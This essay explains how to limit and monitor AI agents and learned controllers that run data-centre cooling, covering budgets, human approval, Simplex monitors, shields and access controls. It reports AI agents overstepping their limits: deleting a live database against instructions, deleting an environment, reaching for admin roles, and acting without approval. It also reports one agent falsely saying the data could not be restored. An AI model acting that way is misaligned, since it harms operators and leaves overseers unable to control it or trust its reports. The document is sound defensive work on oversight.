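Agents with too much access have already caused damage, although the best-known cases come from software, not cooling plants. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin wrote publicly that a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software, had deleted a live database in his project after he told it to make no changes. By his account, the agent also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Separating them removes the agent's access to the live database, so protecting it no longer depends on the agent following an instruction.

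The facts are less settled in a case at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's own AI tools were involved in at least two outages in December 2025. According to a summary of the report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, engineers had allowed an AI coding agent called Kiro to make certain changes, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. An AWS spokesperson told Reuters that the event was brief and was caused by user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

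Amazon then published a rebuttal, which GeekWire described as unusually pointed. The company said a misconfigured role caused the problem, which could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event did not affect computing, storage, databases or its hundreds of other services, that no customer had asked about it, and that the claim of a second AWS outage was "entirely false". According to The Decoder (2026), an AI news site, Amazon's internal review described an outage of cost-management features, and Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

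These accounts disagree about the size and number of the outages and who was to blame, but they are consistent about the mechanism, because an agent can delete an environment only if its role allows it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same thing. That is a reason to fix the role, whoever uses it, but it doesn't show that the agent's choice was irrelevant. Amazon also points out that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, so the prompt either was switched off or did not prevent the deletion. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

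In a later statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon acknowledged that one incident had involved AI tools. It attributed the incident to a user error unrelated to AI, but said its own systems had allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have. A permission list can limit the impact of such an error even when it is unclear whether the person or the tool made it.

A near miss at the AI developer Anthropic is closer to what an operations agent could do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing data,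 and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control.

Low-stakes actions can be irreversible too. In August, ASD (2026) pointed to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not undo the removal.

None of these accounts shows how often such things happen. Wagner (2026), in *AI agents are joyriding through production environments*, reports on a Palo Alto Networks survey that found that businesses let agents change code and live systems but cannot trace or quickly stop them. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it stands to gain from that finding.

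### Small steps and the budgets that cap them

Suppose the only rule for hall 4's plant controller is that no single change may exceed 0.1 °C. The controller makes 288 decisions a day, and if every one goes in the same direction, the setpoint moves by

288 × 0.1 °C = 28.8 °C

in a day without a single violation. Starting from 25 °C, it reaches the 27 °C limit after 20 steps, or 100 minutes. A hard limit stops it there, but the hall has then lost its whole margin without anyone having decided that it should.

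A budget closes this gap by putting caps on several quantities together. Let s be the setpoint now. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Quantity | Cap | What the cap prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Change in one step | 0.1 °C | Sudden jumps |
| Change over any hour | 0.3 °C | Fast movement by many small steps |
| Distance from the last setpoint that a person approved | 1.0 °C | Slow movement over days |
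| Sum of all movements in a day, up and down | 5.0 °C | Constant back-and-forth that wears out valves |
| s itself | At most 27 °C | Exceeding the hall's limit |

With only the step cap and the 1.0 °C cap, a controller that moves steadily upwards reaches the 1.0 °C cap in 50 minutes. The hourly cap extends this to about three hours, which gives staff on a shift a fair chance of seeing the trend. After that, the controller may still move back towards the approved value, but it needs a person's approval to go further.

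The approved value has to stay fixed until a person changes it. If the system resets it to the current setpoint every midnight, the controller can raise the setpoint by 1 °C a day and take a hall from 20 °C to 27 °C in a week, while each day's report shows full compliance.

A budget should also be set for each piece of equipment rather than for each agent. If the plant controller and the operations agent may each move hall 4's setpoint by 1 °C, together they can move it by 2 °C. For the same reason, a site needs a limit on the total change across halls. If all ten controllers lower their setpoints by 0.3 °C in the same hour, each stays within its own budget, but the shared chillers have to supply the extra cooling for all of them.

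An agent can also unintentionally get round a budget by using a different control to reach the same result. In the pump example, halving the speed overheated a busy hall even though the supply setpoint had not changed. Limits are therefore needed on results, such as chip temperature and spare cooling capacity, as well as on controls.

Without approval, the controller can be allowed to lower the supply temperature by more than it can raise it, because a warmer supply brings the chips closer to their temperature limit, while a cooler one mostly wastes energy. There still needs to be a lower limit, because moisture condenses on pipes colder than the surrounding air's dew point, and water near live electronics is hazardous.

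Most budgets for an operations agent are counts. The site might allow it to take at most 2% of a hall's servers out of service in a day, and to move any one job between halls at most once an hour. The second rule would have interrupted the chain of events in the pump example. The agent could have moved the job from hall 4 to hall 9, but when hall 9 overheated too, it would have had to ask a person before trying hall 2. That person might have wondered why two halls had failed in the same way.

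Repeated refusals can also trigger a review by a person. In its automatic mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. A similar rule would work well in a data centre, because an agent that keeps running into its limits has probably misunderstood the situation, or else the limits are wrong, and a person needs to look at either problem.

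### How many proposals a person can review

If an engineer took two minutes to review each of the 288 setpoints that one controller proposes in a day, the work would take

288 × 2 minutes = 576 minutes = 9.6 hours

Reviewing the proposals for ten halls would take 96 hours a day, or twelve eight-hour shifts. Even one hall needs more than one reviewer, because proposals arrive day and night. The reviewer would have to answer each one within five minutes, before the next one replaced it.

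In other cases, a person can't approve the change in time, however many people the site employs. A two-minute review is too slow for the 75 seconds after the facility loop's pumps stop. It is also far too slow for the arrival of a large job, to which Phaidra says its agent responds within ten seconds.

People therefore have to give most approvals in advance. They can approve a controller's range and budget, which might take an hour per hall each month, or ten hours for the site. They can also approve a class of actions by writing down what the agent may do, under which conditions, how often and until when. For the leak response, this might read: "The agent may isolate one rack when two detectors on different controllers report a leak, up to a limit of two racks an hour. This approval expires on 31 March." The expiry date makes people review the approval in case the detectors have changed.

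That leaves a short list of changes for individual approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how short. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its programming interface and had its Claude model rate each one. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an operations agent made 1,000 tool calls a day with the same mix, a person would review about eight because they appeared irreversible. This is a rough comparison because nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and the ratings came from a model that couldn't see everything that happened outside the call. A physical plant may well have a larger share of actions that are hard to reverse.

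### What people catch when they approve

Approval protects a site only if the person would refuse a bad request. Two separate problems can make refusal less likely. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it, even when the evidence against it is in plain view. The other is approval fatigue, where people check less as requests pile up.

The largest published test is Anthropic's study of its own product, Claude Code, which normally asked users for permission before it ran a command. Users approved 97% of these requests, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they were careful, because careful users would also approve 97% if only the other 3% were bad. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text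 of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each setpoint would finish the fiftieth in an hour and forty minutes.

Fatigue explains only part of this result. If every tester had stayed as alert as at the start, about 83% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. Shorter queues would help, but testers were already letting most dangerous commands through in the first few requests. Possible causes are automation bias, not understanding the commands, and having little reason to care about a practice environment, but the study's design can't separate them.

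When Anthropic ran its automated check on the same commands, the check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers approved 800 of those 937, and refused only six of the commands that the check let through. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would therefore have blocked 943 commands and let 110 dangerous ones through.

These figures may not apply directly to a control room. The testers were not working on systems they knew or would have to repair, whereas an engineer at the example site would know that hall 4 is running a large job. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. Its comparison of real sessions also favoured the automated check, but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't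 explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that adding reviewers will fix a weak review. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests and failed independently, together they would catch about 25%. Amazon's mandatory peer review probably does much better, because the peers are engineers who know the system, but this would need to be measured. Any site can test its own review by copying the study's method. It can insert a plainly wrong request into the queue every week or two, make sure that approving it changes nothing, and count how many of these requests the staff refuse.

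The kind of request seems to affect how closely people review it. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual commands. People reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch, but it does suggest that they read them. A request to "move the job from hall 4 to hall 9, which will bring hall 9 to 95% of its cooling capacity; to undo, pause the job" gives an engineer something to disagree with, which is mostly not true of a line of configuration code.

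Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is consistent with its findings, and it makes sense if reviewers get few requests, the requests arrive in a form they can judge, and an automated check has already removed most of the bad ones.

As users gain experience, they seem to approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of its turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and that people needn't approve every action. That seems right for programming, where a mistake usually stays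 in a file until somebody corrects it, but in a data hall the person also has to step in before equipment overheats.

### Local knowledge and manual skill

There is a strong reason to keep people in routine decisions even if they seldom catch a dangerous request: they know things that the agent's data doesn't contain. A technician who walks through the halls may know that a pump has started to sound different, that a contractor left a valve half closed, or that hall 7's sensor reads high on humid days. This knowledge is also hard to write down in advance, as the building managers in the BCOOLER trials found. Each routine approval gives people a chance to use it, and taking them out of routine decisions removes hundreds of these chances a day.

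The catch rates suggest that asking staff to approve a queue of setpoints is a poor way to collect that knowledge. An engineer who approves 288 setpoints is unlikely to remember the half-closed valve when the setpoint it affects comes up. Staff are more likely to use what they know when they set a hall's limits, when they review a month of its results, and when any technician can narrow a limit immediately without justifying it to the agent.

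But the objection gets stronger with time. Staff know how the plant behaves because they have run it, and if they stop running it, the limits they set in three years will be worse than the ones they set today. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) calls this loss of skill an often-overlooked operational risk of AI tools in data centres. Few measurements exist, so the speed of the loss is a guess. As an illustration, a technician who adjusted a hall's cooling by hand 20 times a month might do it twice a year once a controller takes over. A technician hired after that who stayed three years would do it six times, probably never in an emergency.

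A site can slow the loss of skills by having staff run one hall by hand for a shift each month. For the few requests that need individual approval, reviewers could also write down what they would do before seeing the agent's proposal. This takes longer, but it keeps them practising and may make them less likely to accept a bad proposal out of habit.

### The agencies' advice and the operators' reasons

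The May 2026 guidance comes from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It mainly concerns agents built on language models, so it applies better to an operations agent than to a plant controller. Separate guidance from December 2025 covers AI in operational technology. ASD and its partners advise organisations to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, start with limited access and widen it in stages. They want a person to approve any action where an error would have serious consequences, such as a system reset or the deletion of critical records. Until security practices mature, they recommend putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

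Much of this matches the five-question procedure. The agencies recommend sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and they would forbid agents to change their own privileges. They also insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. This rule is important because an agent that has misjudged a situation may also misjudge whether to ask. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is useful, but Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

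The agencies also recommend protecting the logs, which are part of the monitoring, by giving agents no write access to them and holding any deletion request until a person approves it.

The agencies would let several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and add a person only when the stakes are high. This looks weaker than their other suggestions, because agents built on the same language model may all make the same mistake. Independent sensors or a simple program with fixed rules would be a better check.

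Operators who want to let agents control equipment directly have reasons that the guidance doesn't fully answer. O'Brien lists continuous optimisation of cooling and power, fewer human errors, cover where skilled staff are unavailable, and support when operators are under stress. The staffing argument has become more pressing. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of operators reported difficulty finding qualified candidates. An approval rule doesn't protect a site if nobody on duty understands the request.

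The same survey shows that most operators are nowhere near handing over control. It asked 613 of them which operational decisions they would allow an AI system to make, assuming adequate training on historical data:

| Use | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
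| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the listed uses | 6% | 9% |

Most of the changes between the years are small enough to be due to chance, but the order is clear and close to the order in the permission list. Donnellan and colleagues specify that the setpoints would stay within pre-defined ranges, but fewer than a third of operators would agree. The survey measures stated trust, and the question didn't distinguish a plant controller from a chatbot. Donnellan and colleagues expect the answers to shift as operators gain first-hand experience, which few have so far. A lower risk of human error is one of O'Brien's reasons, but the share of operators who see it as a benefit of AI fell from 51% to 40% in a year.

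The risk of using an agent depends on the limits set on it as well as on its task. A mistake in cooling or power control can stop a hall, so the advice to stick to low-risk tasks, read literally, would keep agents out of both. An operator can still follow the intent of that advice by giving the agent a low-risk job instead of control of all of a hall's cooling: moving the setpoint by 0.1 °C, within 1 °C of a value that an engineer chose, with a separate program enforcing the cap.

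Preferring reversibility over efficiency is hard to reconcile with the reasons for buying a controller, because some of the energy savings reduce the time available to undo a mistake. In the example hall, raising the supply temperature from 25 °C to 27 °C cuts the time before the chips slow down after a chiller failure from about 29 minutes to 26. The energy saved may justify losing three minutes, but a person should make that decision knowingly, and a controller rewarded for saving energy will never flag the trade-off for approval.

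Widening an agent's permissions in stages needs evidence too, and a clean approval record is weaker evidence than it looks. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. If engineers have approved 300 job moves and found nothing wrong, that suggests fewer than 1% were bad. But if the engineers notice only 13.6% of bad requests, as the paid testers did, the bound becomes

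3 / (0.136 × 300) ≈ 7%

so as many as one move in 14 could have been bad. Before the site lets the agent move jobs without asking, somebody should go back through a sample of those 300 moves and compare them with the temperatures, flows and job logs that followed.

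## Enforcing the limits outside the agent

If the mechanism that enforces a permission list is inside the agent, it is part of the agent's persistent state, and the agent's own learning can change it. Suppose engineers want hall 4's coolant supply to stay at or below 27 °C. If they take points off the plant controller's reward whenever the supply gets warmer, the controller may learn that the energy it saves outweighs the lost points. If they write the limit into the operations agent's instructions, the agent may lose it when it shortens its notes, as the email agent did, or treat a short test as an exception. If they put the limit in a configuration file that the agent can edit, the agent can raise it to 28 °C to clear an alarm. In 2026, Anthropic and other AI developers reported agents that went beyond their authorised scope, so an instruction alone isn't enough.

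*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that enforce a limit from methods that only encourage an agent to respect it, and puts reward penalties in the second group. It also points out that bounding an action is much easier than bounding its result, as the BCOOLER team found with its temperature limits.

A run-time check is a simple, separately built program that sits between the agent and the equipment. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a function that takes the state of the plant and the controller's proposed action, and outputs the action that the equipment receives. The output is the same as the proposal unless the proposal would risk breaking a limit.

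F-16 fighter jets have a check of this kind for human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft dived. Warnings from the cockpit and the instructor had no effect. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Because the check doesn't depend on how the controller works, engineers don't have to verify the check again when the controller changes, which is a big advantage with a learning controller. If the example site's ten plant controllers each retrained daily, the site would get 3,650 new versions a year, all behind the same check. BCOOLER's filter lacked this advantage because it relied on the same networks that chose the actions. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a check adds to confidence in a controller but can't replace it.

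There are four main designs, and each guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

| Design | What happens to an unsafe action | What the design guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A simple trusted controller takes over | The plant stays within its limits | The switch comes early enough for the trusted controller to recover |
| Shield | A program blocks it or substitutes a permitted one | The agent never breaks a written rule | The shield's model of the plant shows which actions lead to a violation |
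| Safety layer | A program changes it as little as possible | The next readings stay within their limits | The forecast of the action's effect is accurate, and a safe action exists |
| Learning near a trusted policy | A program pulls it back towards the trusted policy's choice | The total cost exceeds the trusted policy's by no more than a set allowance | Engineers know how strongly an action can affect the plant |

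### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture has an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted one that is simple, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. At the example site it could work like this:

1. Every five minutes, the learned plant controller proposes a supply setpoint.
2. Every ten seconds, the monitor reads the hall's sensors and works out whether the fallback controller could still keep the supply at or below 27 °C if it took over at the next check.
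3. If it could, the learned controller stays in charge.
4. If not, the monitor disconnects the learned controller, and the fallback sets the supply to a fixed 22 °C.
5. When the hall has been cool for long enough, the monitor may reconnect the learned controller.

Step 2 tests whether the hall can still recover, which is a stricter condition than being within its limit now. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. Similarly, a hall at 26.9 °C and warming fast is still within its limit but can't be cooled in time to stay there.

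The fallback doesn't have to match the learned controller's performance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this lower requirement as fundamental to Simplex, and it makes the design practical. A PID loop with a cold setpoint wastes energy, but engineers can understand and test all of it.

The monitor and the fallback also need protection from the learned controller's software. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) note that neural networks usually run on large general-purpose software, which gives attackers many ways in and sometimes delivers results late. They put the network in one virtual machine and the monitor, fallback, sensors and motors in another, with a small program called a hypervisor keeping the two apart on a single chip. The fallback can take over when the network's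 answer is late or wrong.

In tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the arrangement prevented faults caused by the learned component. Both systems are much faster than a cooling plant and have far fewer interacting parts. Nesti and colleagues chose a single chip because vehicles have little room or power to spare. A data centre has plenty of both, so it can run the monitor and fallback on a separate industrial controller.

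Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace that proof, so even a neural network could serve as the fallback. This approach helps with groups of aircraft, where a simple fallback may not be good enough. It seems a poor choice for a cooling plant that already has a well-understood conventional controller.

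Designers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) say that it never does in the traditional design. They add a rule for switching back and retrain the controller after a failure. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. The usual remedy is to leave a gap between the thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. At the example site, the monitor might switch to the fallback at about 26 °C and switch back only after an hour below 25 °C. After a third switch in one day, the fallback could keep control until an engineer has found the cause.

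### How early the monitor has to switch

Suppose that at one check the supply is just below the switching temperature, so the monitor does nothing. In the worst case, the supply then warms at its fastest rate until the next check, and keeps warming until the fallback takes effect. The monitor therefore has to switch below the limit by

margin = worst heating rate × (time between checks + time for the fallback to act)

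For illustration, let the worst rate be 0.3 °C a minute, the fallback take three minutes, and the limit be 27 °C.

| Time between checks | Margin | Switching temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.3 × (5 + 3) = 2.4 °C | 24.6 °C |
| 1 minute | 0.3 × (1 + 3) = 1.2 °C | 25.8 °C |
| 10 seconds | 0.3 × (0.17 + 3) = 0.95 °C | about 26.05 °C |

A five-minute check wouldn't work in a hall that normally runs at 25 °C, because the monitor would hand over immediately and the learned controller would hardly ever be in charge. With a ten-second check, the hall could warm by about a degree before the monitor handed over. Checking more often gains almost nothing, since continuous checks would raise the switching temperature only to 26.1 °C. A faster fallback would help more. If it took 90 seconds, a monitor that checked every ten seconds could wait until 26.5 °C to hand over.

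Sensor error must be added to this margin. If a sensor may read 0.3 °C too low, the switching temperature has to drop by another 0.3 °C. Any delay in the reading adds to the time in the brackets.

The calculation also shows what a run-time check can't handle. The rate of 0.3 °C a minute is the fastest warming that the controller can cause by choosing a setpoint. In the earlier heating example, a chiller failure warms the loops by 0.7 °C a minute. With ten-second checks, that would need a margin of 2.2 °C and a switch at 24.8 °C, again below the normal running temperature, and switching would help only if the fallback had another chiller to start. If the facility loop's pumps stop, the hall's loop warms by 14 °C a minute, which would need a margin of 44 °C. No switching temperature can protect against that, so the hall needs standby pumps that start automatically and chips that shut down when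 they overheat.

### Blocking or correcting a single action

Handing over to the fallback gives up the controller's good decisions because of one bad one, whereas a shield works on individual actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), engineers write rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, such as "no drain valve opens until every server in the hall is off". An algorithm combines the rules with a simplified model of the surroundings to work out which actions could lead to a violation. *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines the ideal of minimal interference, in which a shield steps in if and only if the system would otherwise be sure to break a rule. Shields suit equipment with a few distinct states, such as pumps, valves and breakers.

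The main drawback is that somebody has to supply the model. A program can learn it from data, but this weakens the guarantee. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways to estimate the model in simulated tasks. With one method, the final policy had an 8.2% chance of an unsafe episode in an aircraft task, although the chance was zero in some other tasks. Engineers also have to verify a learned shield again whenever it changes, which is the problem the shield was meant to solve.

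For settings that vary continuously, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, developed a safety layer that makes the smallest possible correction. Let a be the proposed action, c the current reading, C its limit, and g a list of how much each control affects the reading. A neural network estimates g from the state of the plant. The forecast for the next reading is c + g·a, where g·a means multiplying each effect by its control's change and adding up the results. The safety layer sends

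a* = a − λg, where λ = (c + g·a − C) / (g·g), or 0 if that is negative

For example, a controller might adjust the temperature and flow of the facility water, both measured in standard steps (the numbers are illustrative). The coolant supply is at 26.5 °C. Raising the water temperature by one step warms the coolant by 0.6 °C, and raising the flow by one step cools it by 0.8 °C, so g = (0.6, −0.8) and g·g = 1. The controller proposes raising the water temperature by one step and lowering the flow by half a step. The forecast is 26.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 27.5 °C, which is 0.5 °C above the 27 °C limit, so λ = 0.5. The corrected action raises the water temperature by 0.7 of a step and lowers the flow by 0.1 of a step, which gives a forecast of exactly 27 °C.

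Which correction is smallest depends on the units. If engineers defined a step of flow as twice as large, the layer would divide the correction differently between the two controls. The formula also assumes that effects are proportional to changes and that only one limit at a time needs a correction. Dalal and colleagues found the second assumption reasonable for an object moving among obstacles, but a cooling plant often runs close to several limits at once.

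"Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces" names data-centre cooling as a motivation, but tests its method on a simulated ball and spaceship. No safety violations occurred with the safety layer in four tasks with ten runs each. Reward penalties led to violations in a significant share of episodes at every setting tested.

The training data might be hard to reproduce in a working data hall, because the network learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions in each task. When each episode instead repeated one fixed random action, the network's forecasts became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. BCOOLER's early models had a similar fault: they were accurate on average but predicted the effects of the controls poorly.

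Cooling researchers have begun to use such corrections. Ullah and colleagues describe a study in which a controller first learned to imitate existing control, and a separate step then corrected its unsafe actions. It had far fewer thermal violations than a controller trained with reward penalties, and it still saved substantial power. A hall with a hard limit would also need a fallback, because the correction may not prevent every violation. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes replacing each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and trying candidate controllers on a digital copy of the data centre first. The *LC-Opt* team plans to develop its guardrails in simulation and then test on hardware, before the agent gets supervised control of a non-critical part of a real site.

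Corrections can mislead a controller that keeps learning. Suppose it proposes 28 °C, the check changes this to 26 °C, and the hall stays cool. If the log records 28 °C instead of 26 °C, the next retraining will teach the controller that 28 °C is safe. The log has to record both the action that reached the equipment and the check's intervention.

### Learning that stays near a trusted policy

Many operators already have a controller that they trust but would like to improve on. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, let a learned controller depart from a trusted one only as long as

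J ≤ (1 + λ) J† + h·b

after every step h. Here J is the total cost so far under the learned controller, J† is the total that the trusted controller would have had, and λ and b set the allowance (this λ has nothing to do with the one in the safety layer). The cost could be the number of degrees above 26 °C, added up every five minutes. Suppose the trusted controller would have reached a total of 20 after 100 steps. With λ = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the learned one may reach 22 + 5 = 27 (all illustrative).

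J† cannot be measured, because only one controller can run the hall at a time. Yang and colleagues get round this by limiting how far each action may be from the trusted controller's choice. To work out how large a departure the allowance permits, engineers need to know the most that changing an action can alter the costs and the plant's later states. They also need to know how quickly the effects of a disturbance fade under the trusted controller. If they overestimate the plant's sensitivity, the guarantee still holds but the savings are smaller.

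The guarantee holds at every step from the first day, when a learning controller usually performs worst. But it applies to a running total, and unused allowance accumulates. A controller that copies the trusted one for 100 steps may then use all of that allowance on one large departure, so a hall also needs a hard limit on the temperature itself. The guarantee is also relative to the trusted controller. If that controller would have overheated the hall in a heatwave, the new one may too.

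Yang and colleagues give cooling as an example but tested their method on scheduling computing work to reduce carbon emissions. In these tests, the method never exceeded the allowance, while the ordinary and constrained learning methods they compared it with sometimes did.

### SOL's safeguards on cloud servers

Small management programs, called agents, run on every cloud server and control how fast its processors run or how much memory each customer gets. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) found 77 kinds of agents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and about 35% were of types that could benefit from learning on the server itself. Engineers can't fully test a learning agent's model in advance, because it learns from customer workloads they haven't seen. SOL is a framework for building learning agents so that a bad model does little harm.

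SOL splits each agent into a part that learns and predicts, called the Model, and a part that acts, called the Actuator. They run in separate loops, so the Actuator can still act when the Model is stuck. Developers have to supply four safeguards:

- The Model discards readings that fail a validity check, such as an impossible value.
- A regular test measures the Model's accuracy. While it fails, SOL withholds its predictions and sends cautious defaults instead, but the Model keeps learning so that it can recover.
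- Every prediction has an expiry time. If no fresh one arrives, the Actuator takes a safe action.
- The Actuator measures the effect on the server or its customers directly, whatever the Model predicts, and stops the agent if the effect is bad.

There is also a clean-up function that stops the agent and restores the server's normal settings. Staff can run it at any time, even if the agent has crashed, without knowing how the agent works.

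The researchers caused failures on purpose in an agent that speeds up processors when a workload would benefit:

| Failure | Effect without the safeguard | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|
| The Model always chooses the highest speed, for a workload that gains nothing from it | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Predictions stop for 30 seconds | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| 5% of readings are impossible values | 17% lower performance | No loss |

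A separate agent, which moves rarely used data to slower memory, shows why one safeguard isn't enough. On a deliberately difficult workload, it met its target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with all of them. With only the Actuator's safeguard, it once took several minutes to recover, because that safeguard reacts only after performance has suffered. The accuracy test prevented the same problem by withholding bad predictions.

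These results come from one server and failures the researchers chose. Impossible readings are easy to catch, but a temperature sensor that reads one degree low would pass a range check. SOL also runs in the same process as the agent, and the agent's developers write the safeguards. This is reasonable for processor speeds, which software can reset almost instantly. A cooling plant could copy the split between Model and Actuator, but its last safeguard should run on separate hardware, and a different team should write the code.

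### Permissions for an operations agent

No heating rate can tell a site when to stop an agent from editing a configuration file. For an operations agent, the equivalent of a run-time check is a set of access controls. Suppose the agent wants to lower the pump speed in hall 6, which is nearly empty. The change could go through these steps:

1. The agent investigates with an account that can read logs and settings but can't change anything.
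2. It writes the proposed change in a fixed format that names the hall, the setting, the old value and the new one.
3. A policy check, which is a program with fixed rules, examines the proposal. It might refuse any change that affects more than one hall, touches an alarm threshold or takes a pump below 70% speed while the hall is busy.
4. If the permission list requires approval, a person decides.
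5. An access service issues a credential to a separate account for changes. The credential covers this setting in this hall and expires after 15 minutes.
6. Just before the change takes effect, the policy check tests the hall's load again, in case a job has arrived in the meantime.

The short expiry limits how long a forgotten or stolen credential is useful, but it doesn't limit the damage within those 15 minutes. An agent can delete a database in seconds, so the credential's scope matters more than its duration. The role that let Kiro delete an environment at Amazon would have been too broad even if it had expired after a minute.

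The rules, the access service and the logs have to be on systems that none of the agent's accounts can write to. The agent may suggest a new rule, but a person has to put it into effect. The policy check also has to keep its own count of changes for the budgets, because the agent's mistakes could make a count in its own memory wrong.

Separate accounts give little protection if the agent can get round them, for example by editing a script that runs under a more powerful account, creating a new account, or asking another agent with wider access to make the change. A site can look for such workarounds by giving a security tester the agent's accounts and a day to try to raise the 27 °C limit. Even if the tester fails, the access controls guarantee only that changes follow the written rules, so a foolish change that breaks no rule will still go through.

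### How the checks themselves fail

Every guarantee that relies on a model of the plant fails if the model is wrong. Hobbs and colleagues say so plainly, and Su and colleagues warn that methods with guarantees in theory may still break limits in real power systems. At the example site, a valve might begin to stick, so that the fallback takes six minutes to act instead of three. The monitor still switches at 26.05 °C, but the supply could now reach

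26.05 + 0.3 × (0.17 + 6) = 27.9 °C

A second monitor from another supplier would have the same error if it used the same three-minute figure. Staff have to remeasure the fallback time regularly and after any work on the equipment, and base the margin on the slowest result.

If the agent and the check share a sensor, a fault in it affects both. If that sensor reads 1 °C low, the true temperature is 27.05 °C when the monitor switches, and it may peak at 28 °C. The check therefore needs its own sensors, preferably of another make, and the temperatures that the chips report can serve as a further comparison. With two sensors, the monitor can use the higher reading and raise an alarm when the two differ. This causes some needless switches, which use extra energy but don't endanger the hall. Maintenance has to be independent too, since a technician who calibrates both sensors against the same faulty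 reference makes both wrong.

Limits can also contradict each other, as BCOOLER's did. Suppose the example site also keeps the supply at least 2 °C above the dew point to prevent condensation. A dehumidifier fails, and the dew point rises to 26 °C. The supply now has to be at least 28 °C under one rule and at most 27 °C under the other. A safety layer has no valid setting to choose, and a fallback with a fixed setpoint of 22 °C would make water condense on the pipes. Extra checks don't help, because they would apply the same rules. People have to decide in advance which limit to relax. They might hold the supply at 27 °C, accept a smaller gap above the dew point and move computing work out of the hall. Engineers can find many of these conflicts by checking a year of past readings for moments when no setting would have satisfied every limit.

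A fallback that nobody uses will slowly stop working. Its valves seize, contractors replace the equipment it was tuned for, and the staff who knew it leave. To guard against this, staff should run drills in which they hand a hall to the fallback, time its response and check that the hall recovers. One drill per hall per month gives 120 a year. If all of them succeed, the rule of thumb from the approval records gives an upper limit of 3/120, or 2.5%, on the failure rate, but only for conditions like those in the drills. Drills on mild nights are weak evidence of how the fallback would handle a full hall on a hot afternoon, so staff should run some at high load, with the supply fairly warm at the start and an engineer ready to step in.

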